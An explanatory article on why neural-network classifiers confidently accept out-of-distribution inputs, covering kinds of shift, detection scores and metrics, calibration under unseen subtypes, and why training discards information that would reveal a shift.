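# Classifier Failures on Inputs That Look Valid to the Classifier

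## When does an unfamiliar input look valid to a classifier?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. An image classifier might sort photographs into a thousand kinds of object, and a speaker-identification system matches a recording to one of the people whose voices it has on file. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which engineers train on labelled examples and usually test on fresh examples from the same source. Inputs like these are called valid, or in-distribution. A classifier in use also receives out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data. Examples include a photograph of an object that fits none of the classes, a known voice over a bad telephone line, and a picture of an animal whose species is missing from the training set.

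Nothing in an ordinary classifier guarantees that it will treat an out-of-distribution (OOD) input differently from a familiar one. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The network still classified every input as a digit, with an average probability of 91%.

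### From input to answer

Consider a photograph of a cat on its way through a network with two classes, cat and truck. It enters as a grid of pixel values. Successive layers turn the grid into a much shorter vector of numbers, the features, and the last layer combines these into one score per class, called a logit. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. For logits z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of class k is

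p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Softmax converts logits of 2 for cat and 0 for truck into probabilities of 88% and 12%, and raising the cat logit to 4 changes them to 98% and 2%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute much of the overconfidence to the exponential in softmax, which pushes probabilities quickly towards certainty. The probabilities must also add up to one over the listed classes, leaving none for "neither".

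The classifier picks the class with the highest probability, and that probability, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is commonly used as its confidence. A system can reject an input, or pass it to a person, if the MSP falls below a threshold such as 0.9. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP as a simple baseline for this purpose, and nine years later *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) still counted it among the most competitive scores. Other scores use values from earlier in the network. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, adjusted for how widely the features of valid inputs spread in each direction.

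Speaker identification works in much the same way, except that the list of classes can change without retraining. *HyVox* (2026), a design for low-power voice recognition, enrols a speaker by cutting 60 seconds of speech into 29 overlapping three-second windows. A network turns each window into a feature vector, called an embedding in speech work, and the average of the 29 becomes that speaker's prototype. The system then compares the embedding of a new recording with every prototype and accepts the best match only if the similarity exceeds a rejection threshold. In this task, called open-set identification, the system must decide which enrolled person is speaking, or that none of them is. A result counts as correct only if the system accepts an enrolled speaker's recording and attaches the right name, or rejects a recording from a guest, who is not enrolled.

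### Kinds of shift

Researchers usually sort OOD inputs by what has changed. Under covariate shift, inputs look or sound different but their correct labels stay the same. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on photographs of cats and tested on paintings of cats. A voice classifier meets the same kind of shift when a familiar speaker uses an unfamiliar microphone or speaks from across a room.

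Changes of this kind can greatly increase errors. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested 18 public systems for speaker verification, the simpler task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. It measured the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. For changes of device or channel, changes of distance, very short recordings and overlapping speech, the average rates were between about 15% and 18%. On a standard test built from English media speech, one recent system has a reported rate of 0.14%. This comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because it sets one strong system against an average that includes weak ones. Still, the best of the 18 had an average error of about 10% across all the benchmark's conditions.

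Semantic shift occurs when an input's true class was not among the training classes. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe a food classifier whose users upload selfies. Another example is a stranger's voice given to a speaker-identification system. None of the available classes is right, so according to the survey the model should make no prediction, but an ordinary classifier still picks a class. In *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026), image models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, assigned pictures of rangoli (a South Asian floor art of geometric and floral patterns) to many unrelated ImageNet classes.

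An unfamiliar input is more likely to look valid to a classifier when it is close to a known class. *Anuvani-LID* (2026) reports that its system for identifying 22 Indian languages and Indian English had more difficulty rejecting unlisted languages related to the listed ones, such as Chhattisgarhi, than rejecting unrelated languages.

Subtype shift, which falls between the other two, occurs when inputs come from unseen varieties of a known class, such as a new species within a known order. The order is one of the classifier's classes, so a correct answer exists, but no training example looked quite like the new input. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, point out that the label stays within the known classes, as it does under covariate shift, but the change is in meaning, not appearance.

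In *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers*, Bafna and Wiesner (2025) tested a widely used language-identification model on German speech in different accents. It was right for 93.4% of recordings in mainstream accents and 61.3% in accents shaped by another language. It often gave the speaker's native language instead. For example, a third of its errors on Polish-accented German were the answer "Polish". The training recordings had no accent labels, so this is only a loose example of subtype shift. Bafna and Wiesner assume that such accents were uncommon in training, but they don't know that the accents were absent.

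Real inputs can also combine several changes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic and covariate shift as two independent axes, so a painting of an animal outside the classifier's classes is shifted along both. Some inputs don't fit this scheme. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) consider a photograph of a cat and a dog side by side, given to a cat-versus-dog classifier. Neither label alone is correct, even though both animals belong to the classifier's classes.

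### Where the difference goes

Whether a system can notice a shift depends on what happens to the difference inside the network, not on the type of shift alone. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is indistinguishable if its features, or its score, fall among those of valid inputs. If the features match, every score computed from them also matches, but inputs with different features can have the same score.

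For example, suppose a toy cat-versus-truck network reduces each image to one feature, "fur", which is near 0.9 for cats and near 0.1 for trucks. Let the cat logit be 10 × (fur − 0.5) and the truck logit be 0. The feature can exceed 1.

| Input | Fur | Answer | Confidence (MSP) | Distance from nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.9 | cat | 98.2% | 0 |
| Truck | 0.1 | truck | 98.2% | 0 |
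| Dog | 0.9 | cat | 98.2% | 0 |
| Sheepskin rug | 1.5 | cat | 99.995% | 0.6 |
| Mossy boulder | 0.5 | tie | 50% | 0.4 |

The dog gets exactly the same score as a cat. A more sophisticated score would not help, because any function of fur returns the same value for two inputs with the same fur. A threshold that rejects this dog must therefore also reject a cat at 0.9. The pixels contained the information that would separate the two animals (the muzzle and ears), but the feature did not capture it. Recovering that information requires a different network, or at least processing the image again in some other way.

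A person would immediately see a dog in the photograph, which is partly why these failures are hard to anticipate. Li and colleagues similarly note that a dog is plainly neither a truck nor a car, but that training a network to tell trucks from cars doesn't require it to learn features that would show this. They also trained a real network, similar to the toy example, on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped those for cats. Researchers can also create such matches deliberately by synthesising model metamers, which are inputs that produce nearly the same activations in a model as a chosen natural input.

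The rug, by contrast, has a fur value of 1.5, far from anything in the training data. MSP only rises as fur moves further to the cat side of the boundary, so the rug gets a higher confidence than any ordinary cat. The features contain the information needed to tell the rug from a cat, but MSP does not use it. A distance score would catch the rug without any change to the network.

Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, which makes the switch harder. A distance computed over all of them can obscure differences in the few that matter, and Li and colleagues found that the useful features vary with the kind of OOD input. Voice embeddings also contain information that their task doesn't require. *What Does the Speaker Embedding Encode?* (2025) tested three older types of speaker embedding on recordings from six handsets and found that the handset could be identified from each type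 with accuracy well above the 16.7% expected from guessing. A score for speaker similarity doesn't report that information separately. Because the test used handsets with known labels, it shows that traces of the equipment remain in the embedding, but not that a detector could recognize a device as new.

The boulder poses the least trouble. Its difference from cats and trucks reaches the confidence score, and a threshold of 0.9 rejects it.

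Dividing differences into those that are lost, unread or visible in the score is useful because each case calls for a different repair, though it is not a standard taxonomy. Which case applies depends on the system as well as the input. The rug's difference is unread by MSP but visible in a distance score, and the dog's might be visible in the score if the network were trained on more kinds of animal.

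### Two kinds of harm

A classifier can be correct to treat an unfamiliar input as valid, as when it computes the same features for a painted cat as for a photographed one and labels the painting "cat".

These failures cause harm in two ways. In the first, the system accepts an input that has no correct class, as when it gives a stranger an enrolled speaker's name or labels a selfie as a dish. The only right response is to reject the input, and choosing better among the listed classes doesn't achieve that. In the second, the input has a correct class but the system confidently gives another, as when it assigns an unfamiliar species to the wrong taxonomic order or identifies accented German as Polish. Rejection is second best here because it prevents the wrong answer without giving the right one, which a better classifier could do.

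Guille-Escuret and colleagues draw a related distinction between robustness (keeping answers correct on shifted inputs) and detection (flagging inputs that may cause trouble). Robustness is often preferable, but it is unattainable when an input has no correct answer. The distinction affects how to interpret an evaluation, since a detector that flagged every painting would appear excellent at detecting shift while discarding many correct answers.

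### How researchers measure the failures

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random valid input scores higher than a random OOD input. Suppose three valid inputs have confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, and two OOD inputs have 0.90 and 0.60. The valid input has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

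AUROC measures how well scores rank valid inputs above OOD ones, so an OOD input can receive high confidence and still be distinguishable from valid inputs. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit experiment, the classifier's average confidence on random noise was 91%, but the AUROC against real digits was 0.90 because most real digits scored higher. Someone who read the confidence as the probability of being right would have been misled, but a well-placed threshold would have caught much of the noise.

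FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that a system accepts at one such threshold, the one that accepts 95% of valid inputs, so lower is better. If that threshold accepts 60 of 100 OOD inputs, FPR@95 is 60%. A system can do well on AUROC and badly on FPR@95. Suppose 90 of 100 valid inputs score above every OOD input and the other 10 score below every OOD input. The AUROC is 0.90, but the threshold has to drop below every OOD score to accept 95 valid inputs, so FPR@95 is 100%.

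Neither number reflects how rare OOD inputs are. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of valid inputs raises about 50 false alarms for every OOD input.

Calibration error is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. It is usually estimated by grouping predictions by confidence, finding the gap within each group, and averaging the gaps weighted by group size. Suppose one group has 80 predictions with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, and another has 20 predictions with an average confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 50%. The gaps are 5 and 10 points, so the calibration error is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 points. On inputs with no correct class, every prediction is wrong, so the calibration error equals the average confidence.

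In selective classification, the classifier declines to answer when its confidence score is low. Heng and Soh describe the result with coverage, the share of inputs that get an answer, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. If a classifier gets three of ten inputs wrong, answering all ten gives 100% coverage and 30% risk. If the three errors have the lowest confidences, declining those inputs leaves 70% coverage and no errors. If they have the highest, declining the three least confident answers discards three correct ones and raises the risk to three in seven, about 43%. Rescaling the confidences can reduce the calibration error but, as Su and colleagues note, it leaves their order unchanged, so it doesn't help when the classifier's most confident answers are wrong.

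## How do these failures differ from ordinary errors on shifted data?

When photographs become blurrier, a classifier makes more mistakes and its average confidence usually falls too. The fall is often too small to keep the classifier well calibrated, but it lets a confidence threshold catch some of the mistakes. A threshold is much less useful for inputs the classifier can't distinguish from valid ones, because its accuracy falls while its confidence stays close to the usual level.

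Unseen subtypes are a good place to measure the difference. They still have a correct class, so accuracy and confidence can be compared directly.

### Confidence on unseen subtypes

Su and colleagues trained image classifiers to name broad classes, such as "dog" or "fungus", using only some of the subtypes in each class. They then tested each classifier on new images of both the seen and unseen subtypes. Except in one diagnostic experiment, they also excluded the unseen subtypes from the data they used to select models and adjust confidence.

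The experiments used five datasets. ImageNet-25 has 25 broad classes, with 383 subtypes seen in training and 3,872 unseen ones. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 come from BREEDS, a benchmark designed for this kind of test, and have two seen and two unseen subtypes per class. The classes in iNaturalist-25 are 25 biological orders, with 3,427 seen species and 3,427 unseen ones. CIFAR-100, a set of very small images, served mainly as a check.

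The five architectures were AlexNet (an early image network), ResNet-18, ResNet-50, and the more recent ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T. All started from random weights. Only AlexNet and ResNet-18 ran on CIFAR-100, so there were 22 combinations of dataset and architecture. The results below are for ResNet-50, except on CIFAR-100, where they are for ResNet-18.

| Dataset | Accuracy, seen → unseen | Confidence, seen → unseen | Calibration error, seen → unseen |
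|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0% → 60.7% | 93.4% → 82.3% | 2.5 → 21.7 points |
| Living-17 | 89.2% → 56.8% | 93.4% → 84.4% | 4.5 → 27.6 points |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0% → 45.3% | 88.1% → 71.8% | 4.4 → 26.5 points |
| iNaturalist-25 | 76.2% → 63.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 10.3 → 19.3 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.7% → 44.8% | 90.9% → 78.5% | 6.2 → 33.8 points |

ResNet-50's confidence on ImageNet-25 would lead us to expect 934 correct answers per 1,000 images of seen subtypes, close to the actual 910. For unseen subtypes, we would expect 823 per 1,000, but the model gets only 607 right.

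Confidence fell less than accuracy in all 22 combinations. Accuracy dropped by 7 to 13 points on iNaturalist-25 and by 29 to 40 points elsewhere, while confidence dropped by 2 to 16 points. Calibration error rose by 5 to 28 points. Newer architectures offered no clear protection, and ViT-B/16 had the largest increase in calibration error on both ImageNet-25 and Living-17.

Confidence also became worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, which selective classification depends on. On ImageNet-25, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 0.93 on seen subtypes to 0.78 on unseen ones. The selective risk, averaged over all levels of coverage, rose from 1.1% to 19.6%. Much of that increase reflects the larger number of errors, but the ranking measure doesn't depend on how many errors there are.

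### The comparison with corrupted images

Perhaps a network that loses 30 points of accuracy loses about 11 points of confidence whatever the cause. To test this, Su and colleagues applied 15 standard corruptions, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each to the images of seen subtypes. For each corruption, they estimated the strength that would lower ResNet-50's accuracy as much as the unseen subtypes did, then compared the losses of confidence.

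For example, suppose one strength of blur lowers accuracy by 25 points and confidence by 15, and the next strength lowers them by 35 and 21. Interpolating halfway between the two gives an 18-point drop in confidence for a 30-point drop in accuracy.

On average across four datasets, corruption lowered confidence by 17.3 points and unseen subtypes lowered it by 9.9, at the same loss of accuracy. Corruption lowered confidence more on every dataset: 18.6 points against 10.8 on ImageNet-25, 19.0 against 8.9 on Living-17, 23.1 against 16.2 on Nonliving-26, and 8.3 against 3.8 on iNaturalist-25. The iNaturalist-25 comparison is the weakest because it rests on only three corruptions, as the others lowered accuracy too much even at their mildest.

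The network was also overconfident under corruption. With accuracy losses matched at an average of about 28 points, confidence fell roughly 60% as much as accuracy under corruption and 35% as much on unseen subtypes. The difference is therefore large but one of degree, and the comparison covers only ResNet-50.

### Attempts to recover the warning

One possible repair is to recalibrate the confidences after training. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a single number, the temperature, which engineers choose using labelled examples. A temperature of 2 turns logits of 4 and 0 into 2 and 0, lowering the confidence from 98% to 88% without changing the answer.

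When Su and colleagues chose the temperature on seen subtypes, ResNet-50's calibration error on unseen ones fell from 21.7 to 17.8 points on ImageNet-25 and from 19.3 to 8.3 on iNaturalist-25. The unseen subtypes got only a mild correction because that was all the seen ones needed. Vector scaling, a more flexible method that adjusts each class separately, did slightly better on ImageNet-25, at 16.6 points, but worse on Living-17, where it left an error of 25.3 points, compared with 19.6 for a single temperature.

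As a diagnostic, they also chose a temperature using the unseen subtypes and their labels. This cut the calibration error on those subtypes to between 2 and 5 points, but it made the network underconfident on seen subtypes, where the error rose to about 10 points. An engineer would therefore have to apply the higher temperature only to inputs from unseen subtypes, which requires knowing which inputs those are.

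Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, report somewhat better results from a different choice of calibration data. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, two of which involved unseen subtypes, and added a small number of unrelated texture photographs to the calibration examples. For single models, this gave the best calibration on shifted data in every task, but it often worsened calibration on valid inputs, including in both subtype tasks. It also tended to make calibration worse when they combined several networks into an ensemble.

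The alternative is to flag images of unseen subtypes before trusting the classifier's confidence. Su and colleagues tested MSP, the Mahalanobis distance and the energy score, which combines all the logits into one number. On ImageNet-25, the AUROC for separating unseen from seen subtypes was 0.72 for MSP, 0.71 for energy and 0.45 for the Mahalanobis distance, which is slightly worse than guessing. On iNaturalist-25, MSP and energy reached only 0.56. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of seen-subtype images, MSP detected 12–16% of unseen-subtype images on the three ImageNet-based datasets and 6% on iNaturalist-25.

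MSP does respond a little to novelty itself. Flagging errors, which are more common on unseen subtypes, doesn't fully explain its modest success, because restricting the test to correctly classified images lowered the AUROC by at most 0.04.

Su and colleagues attribute the failure of the Mahalanobis distance to the training task. A network trained only to name the broad class doesn't have to learn to separate its subtypes, so new subtypes end up among the old ones. This explanation is plausible, but the features must still contain some information that distinguishes new subtypes, because MSP is computed from the same features and reaches an AUROC of 0.72. The Mahalanobis distance misses part of that information.

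Pretraining helped when the researchers froze the features of a ResNet-50 already trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet categories and used them for the ImageNet-25 task. Accuracy still fell by 28.0 points on unseen subtypes, but confidence fell by 14.5 points, compared with 11.2 for the network trained from scratch. The increase in calibration error shrank from 19.2 to 12.8 points, and the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.45 to 0.75. Relative to the loss of accuracy, confidence also fell about as much under subtype shift as under corruption. The sharp contrast between these two shifts may therefore come partly from training networks from scratch on broad labels. Roschewitz and colleagues likewise found that classifiers built on large pretrained models were better calibrated under shift, and attributed the gain to pretraining rather than model size.

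The number of subtypes in training also made a large difference. ImageNet-25 includes 117 seen subtypes of dog, and accuracy on unseen dog subtypes was 96.0%, with a calibration error of 2.2 points. For big cats, which have only three seen subtypes, accuracy fell from 96.0% on seen subtypes to 5.3% on unseen ones, and the calibration error reached 80.6 points. Across the 25 classes, overconfidence was strongly associated with having fewer seen subtypes (the rank correlation between overconfidence and the number of seen subtypes was −0.82).

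Classes with more subtypes could differ in other ways, so Su and colleagues also varied the number of subtypes directly while keeping the number of images per class fixed. Increasing the number of seen subtypes per class from one to four reduced the gap in calibration error from 30.6 to 22.6 points. This is fairly good evidence that variety itself helps, though four subtypes is still far fewer than 117.

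### Why stranger inputs can be easier to catch

More encouragingly, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that a network's predictions often drift towards one constant answer as inputs become less like the training data. This answer is close to the best one the network could give without using the input. For a classifier trained on ten equally common classes, that best answer is a probability of 10% for each class.

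They measured how strange a shift was by how easily a simple model could learn to tell the original data from the shifted data. Across eight datasets of images and text, predictions generally moved closer to the constant answer as the shift grew stranger. The trend appeared with three training objectives and in both convolutional networks and transformers. The result for Amazon reviews is weaker evidence than the others, because the shifted set contained only reviews the classifier got wrong, and wrong answers tend to have lower confidence anyway.

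In the proposed explanation, a trained layer responds strongly to the few directions in which its training inputs vary. Strange inputs line up less well with those directions, so their signal weakens as it passes through the later layers. The effect of the biases remains, because these are fixed numbers that each layer adds whatever the input.

Suppose the final biases are zero and a cat photograph produces logits of 4 for cat and 0 for truck, which gives a confidence of 98%. If an odd input produces features a quarter of the size, the logits are 1 and 0 and the confidence falls to 73%, and if the features are all zero, it falls to 50%.

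Kang and colleagues checked this account by measuring the features of networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. The signal in later layers shrank as they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs. When they set the signal to zero at a late layer, the biases alone produced an output close to the constant answer. They also proved a version of the shrinking result for a simplified class of networks, but they don't fully explain when the drift occurs.

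Their datasets include Living-17 and Nonliving-26, but their finding is compatible with the one on unseen subtypes. One concerns the direction in which predictions move, and the other how far they move. In tests by Su and colleagues, ResNet-18's average confidence on Living-17 fell from 94.0% to 86.0%, which is a move towards caution. But it remained well above the accuracy, which fell to 61.4%, and above the roughly 6% that a fully cautious prediction would give each of the 17 classes.

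The drift toward a constant answer is also useful only if that answer is safe. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action, with +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best constant policy is to abstain. On four datasets, these networks abstained more often as the shift grew and received higher rewards than ordinary classifiers, which never abstained. The ordinary classifiers had no confidence threshold and would probably have done better with one.

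Strange inputs are also easier to detect in benchmarks. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) describes the usual division into near-OOD data, which differ from valid inputs mainly in meaning, and far-OOD data, which also look different. In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested MSP on an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and found an AUROC of 0.76 on near inputs and 0.85 on far ones. They argue that far inputs mostly fail to activate the features typical of the class the network assigns them to, while near inputs activate those features much as valid inputs do. In the toy network from the previous section, the dog is a near input and the mossy boulder is a far one.

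"Easier" is still relative. The FPR@95 in the same test was 66% on near inputs and 51% on far ones.

### Where strangeness gives no warning

Classifiers assign extremely high confidence to some very strange inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this is unavoidable for a common type of network if inputs can be arbitrarily large.

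ReLU is an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. A network built from it divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function, plus a constant, in each. Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Because there are finitely many regions, αx eventually enters one and never leaves. From then on, the logit for class k is

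f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k,

where v_k and a_k are fixed. Unless two classes have exactly the same slope v_k · x, one logit pulls ahead of the others without limit, and softmax turns the growing lead into a probability approaching 1. If the lead is simply α, the confidence with two classes is 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10. Temperature scaling only postpones this, since it divides the lead by a constant.

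Real images have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not directly apply to them. But Hein and colleagues used the same method to scale up random noise until a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was 99.9% confident. When they brought the pixels back into the valid range, the confidence remained above 95% for 99.9% of the images.

The CIFAR-10 classifier was also more confident on ordinary smoothed noise than on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look far more like its training data. Its average confidence was 82.5% on the noise and 76.4% on the photographs. A digit classifier was less confident on noise, as expected, averaging 46.3% compared with 82.1% on handwritten letters.

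These results are compatible with the drift towards caution because inputs can differ from the training data in more than one way. The drift depends on the features shrinking, while scaling an input up makes the signal grow. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions in which the features grew. In one, a network that estimated people's ages from photographs gave higher ages as the researchers added speckled noise. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

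In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) tested a network that used GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU, and its output also diverged on both sides of the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) offers a mathematical remedy for this kind of overconfidence, which is to add an extra class that eventually dominates the original ones.

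Deliberate searches can find other exceptions. *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits* (2025) reports synthetic images that are far from the training data but still receive confident labels. The choice of detector also matters. In Shin and Kim's tests, ASH, which alters a network's activations before scoring them, had an AUROC of 0.96 on far inputs with ResNet-50. With the Swin-T architecture, its AUROC was 0.45 on far inputs and 0.46 on near ones, both worse than guessing.

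### Reacting too much and reacting too little

Adversarial perturbations are another well-known source of confident errors. An attacker makes a small change to an image, often too slight for a person to notice, and the classifier is so sensitive to it that its answer changes even though the correct one has not.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with changes that alter the correct answer but not the classifier's answer. In its example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and some classifiers still answer "3". These classifiers react too little to the change, a fault known as excessive invariance. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes it as ignoring changes that matter for the task.

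A classifier needs some invariance, since it should give the same answer when a cat moves slightly to the left, but it is difficult to choose which changes it should ignore. If engineers train a digit classifier to keep its answer for every image within a certain pixel distance of a 3, and that distance is large enough to include a 5, the classifier must label that 5 as a 3 to meet the requirement. The same distance can still exclude some harmless variations of the 3, because pixel distance is a poor guide to meaning. Tramèr and colleagues found that defences against adversarial perturbations increased errors from excessive invariance.

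An unseen subtype can cause a similar lack of reaction even when no one has altered the image. The bigger difference is that an adversarial perturbation has a large effect inside the network and can push confidence above its normal level. For the CIFAR-10 classifier that Hein and colleagues tested, average confidence was about 100% on adversarial images and 94.9% on ordinary test images, so most of the images rejected by a low-confidence threshold would have been ordinary ones. An indistinguishable input has no such effect, and confidence stays in its normal range.

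The table gives the typical pattern for each kind of failure, though individual inputs can depart from it.

| | Ordinary shift error | Adversarial perturbation | Indistinguishable input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A change in appearance weakens or distorts the features | The network reacts too strongly to a small change | The features lose an important difference, or the score ignores it |
| Confidence | Usually falls, but by less than accuracy | Can stay high or rise | Stays near its level on valid inputs |
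| Remedy | More varied training data, recalibration, a confidence threshold | Training on perturbed inputs, at the risk of excessive invariance | A different score if the information is unread, or different features if it is lost |

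## Why do trained classifiers discard the information that would reveal a shift?

When a network learns to sort microscope images of colon tissue into six types, all its training images share the look of stained tissue. That look would easily distinguish them from a chest X-ray or a street scene, but it doesn't help tell one tissue type from another. Training rewards the network only for telling the types apart, so nothing in training pushes the network to preserve information about the shared look.

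Training can remove a network's response to a property that never varies in the training images. Suppose one input measures how far an image's colour departs from the usual stain, and is zero for every training image. Training adjusts a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so it never corrects the weight on this input. Most training also includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If it removes 0.01% per step, the weight halves about every 7,000 steps, and the network eventually stops responding to colour. Without weight decay, the weight would keep its random starting value, and a green image would still produce unusual features.

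Training may therefore erase information the classifier doesn't need, or leave it unused. A recent theorem predicts complete erasure under ideal conditions, but experiments mostly show partial loss.

### The domain-feature-collapse theorem

The theorem uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose half the images in a batch show colon tissue and half show something else. The features carry one bit of information about which half an image belongs to if they always reveal it, and zero bits if they reveal nothing about it.

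The information bottleneck, an idea from the physicist and computer scientist Naftali Tishby and his colleagues, describes good features as those that keep what predicts the class and little else. For an input x, features z and class y, the aim is to minimise

I(x; z) − β I(z; y),

where I stands for mutual information. The first term is a charge for everything the features retain about the input. The second is a reward for what they reveal about the class, and β sets the size of the reward.

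In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) apply this objective to a classifier whose training images all come from one domain, such as colon slides or satellite pictures. They divide each input into class features, which determine the label, and domain features, which show that the input belongs to the domain, and assume that the two are independent. Their theorem states that if z keeps all the information about the class and minimises the objective, then z has exactly zero mutual information with the domain features.

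The proof compares all the feature vectors that keep full information about the class. These all have the same reward, so the best one stores the fewest bits in total. Features built only from the class part of the input can shrink to the size of the label. Features built only from the domain part contain no information about the class, so they are ruled out. Features built from both parts must either use extra bits to store domain information or drop some class information to make room for it.

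For example, suppose two tissue types are equally common, so the label carries one bit of information, and the stain is equally likely to be pale or dark whatever the type. Let β be 5. Features that encode only the tissue type get a score of 1 − 5 = −4. Features that also encode the stain get a score of 2 − 5 = −3, which is worse because lower is better.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The theorem's ideal features are just the class label in another form, so every image of one tissue type would have to produce equivalent features. Ordinary training doesn't require this, because it minimises classification error with no explicit penalty for retaining information.

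*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) shows that good predictions do not determine what a classifier's features contain. If we append an extra number to any classifier's features and make the last layer ignore it, every prediction stays the same, but the features carry more information. Only something beyond the predictions, such as weight decay or a narrow layer, can favour the version without the extra number.

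Weight decay provides some of the pressure to discard information unrelated to the class. In the follow-up paper *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) analyse a linear model with weight decay and find that its best solution ignores every direction unrelated to the class. A change of domain along one of those directions therefore leaves the features unchanged. Deep networks are under similar pressure, but the linear result doesn't guarantee that they ignore every such direction.

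Researchers can check what information a trained network keeps by freezing it and training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some other property from its features. Sevetlidis did this with two collections of images in several visual styles, such as photographs and drawings. Although the networks' task was to name objects, their features kept much of the style information. The probe identified the style of 94.9% of images in one collection, PACS, and 66.7% in the other, OfficeHome. But this isn't a strict test of the theorem, which concerns training on a single domain.

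A second experiment measured the effect of training more directly. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, took an ImageNet-trained network and trained it further to sort photographs of living things into 40 biological families. A probe was used to identify which of 277 species each photograph showed, a detail the family task doesn't require. It was correct for 46.2% of photographs before the family training and 42.9% afterwards. When the network was limited to 64 features instead of 512, the figure fell to 31.5%, still far above the 0.4% expected from guessing. Training therefore removed some of the species information, and limiting the network to fewer features removed more of it.

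The same paper also reports nearly complete erasure in an artificial task. When the network had a narrow feature layer, the probe identified the value of an irrelevant variable with five possible values 20.0% of the time, as expected from guessing. With a wider layer, the probe was right 31.3% of the time. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is gone, since a more powerful probe might find it.

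The training method also affects how much information a classifier discards. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) describes networks that had to classify a photograph while ignoring a handwritten digit in the same input. In these networks, label smoothing, which trains the network toward slightly less than 100% confidence in the correct class, removed much of the information about the digit from the final features, while standard training left more of it.

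Some information disappears because of a network's architecture. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, tested how well a simple decoder could reconstruct small patches of each layer's input from that layer's output. In seven of nine ImageNet networks, excluding layers that process only one position at a time, the share of variation the decoder recovered fell from nearly 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last. Layers with random weights also lose information, and the effect of training varied across architectures. The strongest predictor of recoverability was how many directions of variation a layer had to compress into its outputs.

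Testing the theorem directly would require measuring the mutual information, which is difficult. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that in a network with no randomness, the usual quantities are either infinite or constant, whatever the weights. Partly for this reason, researchers still disagree about an influential 2017 claim that networks first fit their labels and then compress their inputs. Spiridonov and colleagues note that later studies reached different conclusions depending on the activation function, the task and the estimation method.

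The bottleneck objective is also a poor guide to partial compression. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) shows that adjusting β cannot produce the full range of trade-offs between compression and prediction when the input fully determines the label, as the theorem assumes.

The independence assumption can also fail. Suppose one hospital supplies most of the images of one tissue type and uses a slightly darker stain. The stain's darkness then helps predict the tissue type, so keeping that information can lower the classifier's training loss.

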